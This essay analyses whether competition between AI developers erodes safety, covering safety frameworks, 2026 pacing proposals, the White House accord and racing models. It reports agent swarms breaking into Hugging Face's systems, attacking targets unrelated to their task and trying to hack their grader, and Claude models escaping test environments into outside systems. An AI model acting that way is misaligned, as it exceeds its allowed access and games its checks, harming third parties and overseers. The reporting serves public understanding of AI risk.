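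An invented example shows how both could happen. Suppose a month of testing would save a developer $300 million in expected accident costs. If its rivals also test for a month, the delay costs it $100 million in sales. If they don't, the delay costs it $500 million because customers leave. The developer will test only if its rivals do. Now suppose testing also earns it a reputation for care, which brings in recruits and customers worth $250 million. Testing is now worth $550 million, so the developer tests whatever its rivals do. Its rivals then lose fewer customers by waiting, so they may start testing too.

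In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks responsible practices spread between companies through hiring. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of such a practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. But he identifies the practice only as "X", and his theory reflects well on the company he runs. He also grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but speeds up the whole field.

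If a company dropped or shortened planned safety work to keep up with rivals, that would be good evidence of a race to the bottom. Amodei's theory would have good support if rivals adopted a practice after the leader did and kept it when it became burdensome. Publishing a policy takes little effort, so a widely copied policy is weaker evidence than a delayed release.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

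In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was both ahead and careful, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

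OpenAI cited the promise again in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one of the ways it had tried to give itself good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves the promise out. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint delay, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to give up its own project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so its status is unclear.

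Rivalry with Anthropic could explain why OpenAI left out a promise to stop competing, but so could OpenAI's investors, who would hardly welcome one. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit company, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). It would have had to satisfy the same investors even without a close competitor.

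### Anthropic's 2023 policy and its imitators

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind, according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer.

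*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that a footnote contained an exception to Anthropic's commitment to pause. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it so that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to press the US government to act. The commitment therefore depended on rivals' conduct from the start, though many readers took it to be unconditional.

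OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI 2023), on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's. This is the best evidence for a race to the top, but at least some of the pressure to adopt Anthropic's template came from governments. Britain asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul the following May to publish frameworks.

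Anthropic (2026) adds that some companies have built filters like its own against biological weapons. That would be stronger evidence than a framework, because filters take work to build and can block legitimate customers. Anthropic also credits voluntary frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. If Anthropic's example influenced those laws, it now affects rivals that don't care about their reputation for safety.

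### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to such harm, also needs safeguards during development. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

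OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and find that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause applies only after the rival has released the system, so plans to release one would not be enough. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met each condition.

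Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI (Fortune (2025)). The newsletter ailabwatch, which follows the companies' safety work, considered the new version of the framework clearly better than the old one in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, but thought it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

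### Anthropic's 2026 revision

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits on its own to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes safety goals, but these are not "hard commitments". Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

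An appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, that term meant models that could produce in one year the AI progress that would take two years at the 2018–2024 pace. The last row of the table shows a case that the appendix omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if it needs time to do so, but only while it has a significant lead |
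| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless | Nothing specific | No |

People who fear a race worry most about the case in the last row, which is also a likely one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out only about three months behind the best closed models, so Anthropic would find it hard to show that nobody else was close. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that sentence, which does not commit the company to pausing.

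The July version also redefines "highly capable model". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic would not count the second condition as met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much.

Anthropic's stated reason for the February revision is close to the first half of the invented example. It argued that if one careful developer paused and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened the commitment because of competition it expected, not because a pause had already lost it customers. Firstpost reported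 that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive made the same argument to TIME about competitors "blazing ahead".

Competition very probably contributed to the change. A company has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals when it weakens a promise, but this explanation was awkward for Anthropic, which had said its example would raise everyone's standards.

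Anthropic also gave reasons that do not depend on rivals. It had found that its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies finished. Federal politics had turned towards growth and competitiveness, and researchers at RAND, a policy institute, considered the highest level of security "currently not possible" for anyone. A company without competitors would still have had these problems, but it could have waited for better tests and security before training its next model.

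Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but later viewed it more favorably. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals lacked similar ones. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, which gave it a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports a harsher view among people who follow the companies closely. Many think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no laboratory's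 safety promises are worth anything.

### What the companies did

Testing time before release would be the most direct measure of conduct, but companies publish little about it. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers who once had several months now sometimes had only days. OpenAI says this is because it improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so relies more on automated tests. A small update may need less testing than a new model, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities had turned up only two months into testing.

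In 2025, several safety reports came late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and its first safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety report in August. These cases fit the theory that companies in a hurry cut corners, but they could also reflect loose rules about which releases need a report or, at xAI, a lack of interest in writing one.

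Google and Anthropic's early chatbots provide better evidence. Both companies held their chatbots back, then gave up this caution once rivals had released something similar. OpenAI also delayed releasing the full GPT-2 in 2019, but Altman now considers the worry behind that delay misplaced. A company can become less cautious because it thinks it was wrong about a danger, and from outside this would look much the same as responding to competition.

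In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted use of its models for military purposes. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War on 28 February, taking business that Anthropic had refused. Desmarais reports that some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, so the episode is evidence for both theories.

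The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the grades from summer 2025. Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek each got an F. In the next edition, in December, again no company scored above a D. The institute wants much stricter limits on AI, so it may grade harshly. Even so, Anthropic was much closer to its rivals than to a good grade. Meta's F also suggests that a company with plenty of advertising revenue does not necessarily spend it on preparing for such risks.

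### What experts expect from competition

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks. Using the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Competitive dynamics, a race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

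If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to about 7 percent. The same precautions lowered their estimate for dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to about 12 percent. The experts therefore seem to think that precautions would reduce the risk from competition by a larger proportion than the risk from dangerous capabilities.

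In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less extreme. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. The definition the experts received assumed that competition makes companies less careful, so the study does not test whether it does. Competitive dynamics was not among the five risks the experts most often chose as a top concern.

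### Whether commercial success pays for safety

The companies reply that they can't do useful safety research without commercial success. Frontier models cost billions of dollars, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Anthropic's argument against a unilateral pause also relies on this claim. The claim is plausible, since many tests of AI agents require a capable agent. But it justifies pursuing commercial success only if a company spends enough of the proceeds on safety.

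OpenAI's record gives some reason for doubt. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. His complaint supports the view that competition crowds out safety work, though his move to Anthropic is also the kind of decision that Amodei hopes rivals will notice.

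Developers have a commercial reason to prevent some harms. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its developer will lose that customer. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets work much less well when an accident hurts people who never bought the product, especially if it is catastrophic. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Preventing this is worth $100 billion to society. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its owners can't lose more than that, so prevention is worth only $10 billion to them.

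Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also points out that one terrible accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's. Each developer would therefore gain if its rivals were more careful, but each could also leave the expense to the others. An agreement between them would help, but in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the legal scholar Felstead argues that fear of breaking antitrust law may keep developers from cooperating on safety, even where the law would allow it. Anthropic had already asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of cooperation were legal.

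## July to December 2026: attempts to slow down together

In 2026, people inside the leading companies began to call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Most of them wanted every leading developer to do it at once. Anthropic had similarly said in June that it would stop development altogether only if other well-resourced laboratories stopped too.

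In July, employees of the companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures. They warned that automated research could advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

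Amodei signed, and so did the most senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines. John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, said he wanted labs to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. People who build the models know more than outside critics about the pressure to hurry, but an executive who signs such a statement can also use it to blame competitors for his own company's choices.

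### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pauses

That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being told to. By his account, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the grader that scored its work. Developers already knew that coding agents sometimes cheat their graders, but attacking another company's computers went much further.

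Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried about a more capable swarm with the same aims. He thought that within 6 to 12 months one might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one person's forecast, and he runs OpenAI's closest competitor, but he added that milder incidents had happened at his own company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

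OpenAI paused some of its model development twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

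These pauses are the best evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, but they were short. At the doubling time that METR found, a complete stop of 11 days leaves a developer's time horizon about 7 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI also had an easier reason to stop than a general worry about speed, because it was repairing its own containment.

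Some employees had lost patience by then. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

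### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records when the replies came. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman agreed at half past twelve. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, wrote at seven in the evening that the direction was correct and the details needed work.

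In the essay, Amodei argues that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models then could not deceive people or carry out attacks well enough for researchers to learn much from them. Current models can do both well enough, so studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

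| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company, check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models | Each company |
| Democratic coordination | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democracies, with government support |
| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | Governments |

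Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI made the same commitment within days. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

If developers agreed to limit their training, each would want to know whether the others were complying. A developer could not learn this from a rival's press releases, but an evaluator with access to the rival's network might be able to find out, though evaluators do not slow anything by themselves.

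Support for a joint slowdown was narrower than the replies of 12 September suggested. Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and can act on its own. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement in July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the field, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of companies to control the effort.

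### The White House Accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as *AISN #83* explains (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. No Chinese developer took part.

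Mascellino sets out the duties. Each company should

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, and keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
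- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but it is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

None of its four duties limits how fast a company may train or release models. Zuckerberg and Huang signed about two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown, so they presumably did not see it as a slowdown. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

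The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. How much the audits reveal will depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls this a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the problem is real, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

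### Writing a speed limit into law

By November, Amodei wanted legislation. His second essay proposes five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Only the last two deal directly with speed. He also wrote that Anthropic's embedded evaluators had started work and that the company had taken other first steps towards the framework, which it hoped to formalise.

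Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei on two disputes that have held up earlier bills. Amodei thinks a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also thinks a company that follows the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

OpenAI had published its position days before Amodei's September essay. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessments, clear rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. He said OpenAI would work with other frontier developers with or without government support, and would advocate international methods for deciding when development should slow or stop.

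But Altman and Amodei may mean different things by pacing. Altman wrote that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because of the cost of monitoring and safety cases. By that description, a company that does its safety work properly is already pacing, no matter how fast it moves, whereas Amodei's fourth principle would restrict the speed itself.

Competition law is one reason to go through Congress. American law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and the government has applied this to research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price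 competition led to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that defendants cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

A company may therefore slow down by itself, and rivals may lobby together for a law. But if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI privately agreed that none of them would train a larger model before next summer, they would run a serious legal risk. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A voluntary accord does not change the law, even with the president's signature. A statute limiting the pace of development would, because each company could slow down by obeying the government, without an agreement with its rivals. The fear of lawsuits that Felstead described could discourage even the meetings that the accord calls for.

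### What the companies did after September

OpenAI held its annual conference for software developers on the day of the accord, during its own training pause. While Altman was speaking, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. At the conference, OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products designed to act more independently, and launches continued through the autumn.

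| Date in 2026 | Company | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | OpenAI | A personal assistant and other agent products |
| 8 October | Google | Gemini Agent, for selected customers |
| 4 November | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, with open weights |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 2 December | OpenAI | Dots, its personal agents, for $20 subscribers |

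Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. That was five points above the previous best. At the pace since September 2024, about 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes roughly four months. Epoch AI noted that the result was above the earlier trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within about a week.

Purchases of compute did not fall either. The amended filing that put Anthropic's commitments at almost $900 billion came less than two months after Amodei's first essay. But some of that compute will serve customers or safety research, and a company with a large supply of chips can still train more slowly.

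OpenAI's stated plans give mixed evidence of a slowdown. Altman said in September that the company would delay its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Delaying is costly for a company that needs so much money, though Basu also cites a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Brockman's December memo still made revenue the priority.

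By early December, the only measurable slowdown was in OpenAI's training during its own pauses. This is limited evidence that the companies were insincere, because much of what they released in November was probably trained before September. A slowdown that began with Amodei's essay might not be visible in test scores until 2027. Progress might also have been faster without the new safety work, but nobody outside the companies can measure that.

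### Objections and replies

On the evening of 12 September David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would prove that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to shape rules to keep competitors out. Amodei gives this suspicion some support in his essay, where he promises that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

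Amodei replies that Anthropic accepted evaluators before anyone required it to, and that he wants it to remain liable for harm. The suspicion also fits some of his proposals better than others. Audits and evaluators cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they favour the large one. A limit on the most advanced capabilities would mainly hold back the leading companies, while followers could keep advancing until they reached it. The leaders would gain on each other more slowly, but they would lose some of their lead over everyone else.

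Berkowitz suggests that the industry had a different motive, and that volunteering for restraint may have been its only way to avoid harsher rules written by others. Data centres were unpopular, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. This motive could explain the timing even if the executives also meant what they wrote.

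Sacks's dare also includes the complaint that a promise to slow down requires no sacrifice if it takes effect only when every rival joins in. Anthropic's June condition and its revised safety framework are both open to this charge. Anthropic's standing reply is that pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace, and Amodei adds that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic does the right thing only some of the time when doing so would hurt it in the near term. OpenAI's pauses are a better answer than either argument, because OpenAI gave up training time regardless of what anyone else did.

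The objection about China limits the plan most. Sacks and others argue that Chinese developers, who have shown no similar wish to slow down, would catch up. Amodei accepts the premise and writes that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead, or projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

How much time this allows depends on the size of the lead. If American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep their present pace, the Americans could spend 18 months on a year's worth of progress before the Chinese caught up. With a three-month lead, they could spend 15 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of two to three months suggests that the real lead, even counting unreleased models, is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

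He therefore has to extend the American lead over China or persuade China to join the slowdown, and he proposes trying both. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills meant to restrain China's progress, and his plan keeps American controls on chip exports. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The two efforts may conflict, since China has less reason to agree to a slowdown with a country that is trying to keep it behind. But if the Chinese government expects to stay behind, it might prefer an agreement to a race it is losing.

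Other critics think the plan is much too weak. Sanders wants a ban, and Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a campaign called Team Human that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks that by competing at the frontier, the company draws others into the race as well as better practices.

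Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first and because AI could do enormous good. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, but he believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Much of the disagreement about speed is about whether this belief is correct. If careful engineering can make very powerful AI safe, an extra year of it would help a great deal. If nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe, the extra year would mostly postpone the danger, and a speed limit would have to last until somebody finds out.

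## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

The main argument that convergence speeds up the race is that a short lead is worth more when companies sell nearly the same product than when each has its own kind of product and its own buyers. If two coding agents differ only in quality, customers will pick the better one even when the gap is small, and investors will follow the customers.

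In a hypothetical example, two companies share a market of $100 billion a year, and one has the better model for three months. If only 5 percent of the market switches to the better model, the lead brings in an extra $1.25 billion. If 40 percent switches, it brings in an extra $10 billion, so a month's delay for safety tests costs the leader eight times as much.

But customers who switch easily can also switch back. If the rival catches up and recovers its share, the lead was worth only three months of sales. Claude Fable 5.2's record on Epoch AI's index was unmatched for only about a week. Being first is worth much more than being second only if something makes the lead last, such as investment that pays for the next model's chips, or models that speed up research.

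Evidence from other industries supports part of the argument. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied the American patents of British firms and found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Their explanation is that fiercer competition gives level firms more reason to pull ahead but gives firms that are behind less reason to catch up. Suppose a firm that is ahead earns 50, a firm that is behind earns nothing, and two level firms earn 30 each under mild competition but only 10 each under fierce competition. Pulling ahead then gains a level firm 20 under mild competition and 40 under fierce competition, while catching up gains a firm that is behind 30 under mild competition and only 10 under fierce competition.

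The leading AI developers are nearly level, so on this account fierce competition should speed them up. The prediction about firms that are behind fits less well, since Meta and xAI have spent heavily to catch up. Aghion and colleagues also predicted that firms under debt pressure may innovate more, which could apply to a company with compute commitments as large as Anthropic's. But patent counts do not show whether firms took more risks to make their inventions.

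### How careful to be

The best-known model of racing and safety, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), is older than the companies' shared strategy. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

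A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. Its cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

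*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make everyone less careful. A larger *μ* makes everyone more careful, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Knowledge about rivals also tends to increase the danger. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
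|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 gives 0.1. AI developers publish test scores, so they are closer to this case than to one in which capabilities are unknown. If their shared strategy has narrowed the capability gap between their AI systems, that alone would make the leader less careful in this model.

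More teams generally mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected payoff. For example, if the winner gains 100 when all goes well, everyone loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the two outcomes are equally likely, the winner's expected payoff is −100. A firm that stays out while another wins expects −150, so a firm that cannot stop the others would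 rather win.

This could explain why executives warn about AI while building it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm can also gain from a believable promise to be careful, since its rivals should respond by slowing down. In the model, extra resources always speed up development, but they can also make it safer when there are few firms, so limiting compute would not always improve safety.

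### Gan's race between three companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. The race covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and each company uses 50 percent of its compute to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers.

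A company that halves the share of its compute used for research finishes after 22.1 months, rather than the 36 one might expect, because progress depends on the square root of research compute and compute keeps growing.

The danger comes partly from using capable models and partly from training stronger ones. A year of safety research at the full-speed rate reduces all later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If companies slow down, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant, so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

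A catastrophe destroys all three companies' future profits. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of their combined value. Arriving early improves a company's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level.

Gan then calculates how much an extra month must lower *H* before a company will accept the delay.

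| Why a company resists another month of delay | Reduction in *H* needed |
|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.0025 |
| It ignores the danger its speed creates for its two rivals | 0.0050 |
| It would be less likely to win the prize | 0.0750 |
| Total | 0.0825 |

If all three companies followed a common rule on research shares, only the first reason would remain. The rule would be set using the danger to all three, and because they would arrive together, slowing down would not change any company's chance of winning. They would therefore keep slowing down until another month of delay lowered *H* by only 0.0025.

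| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
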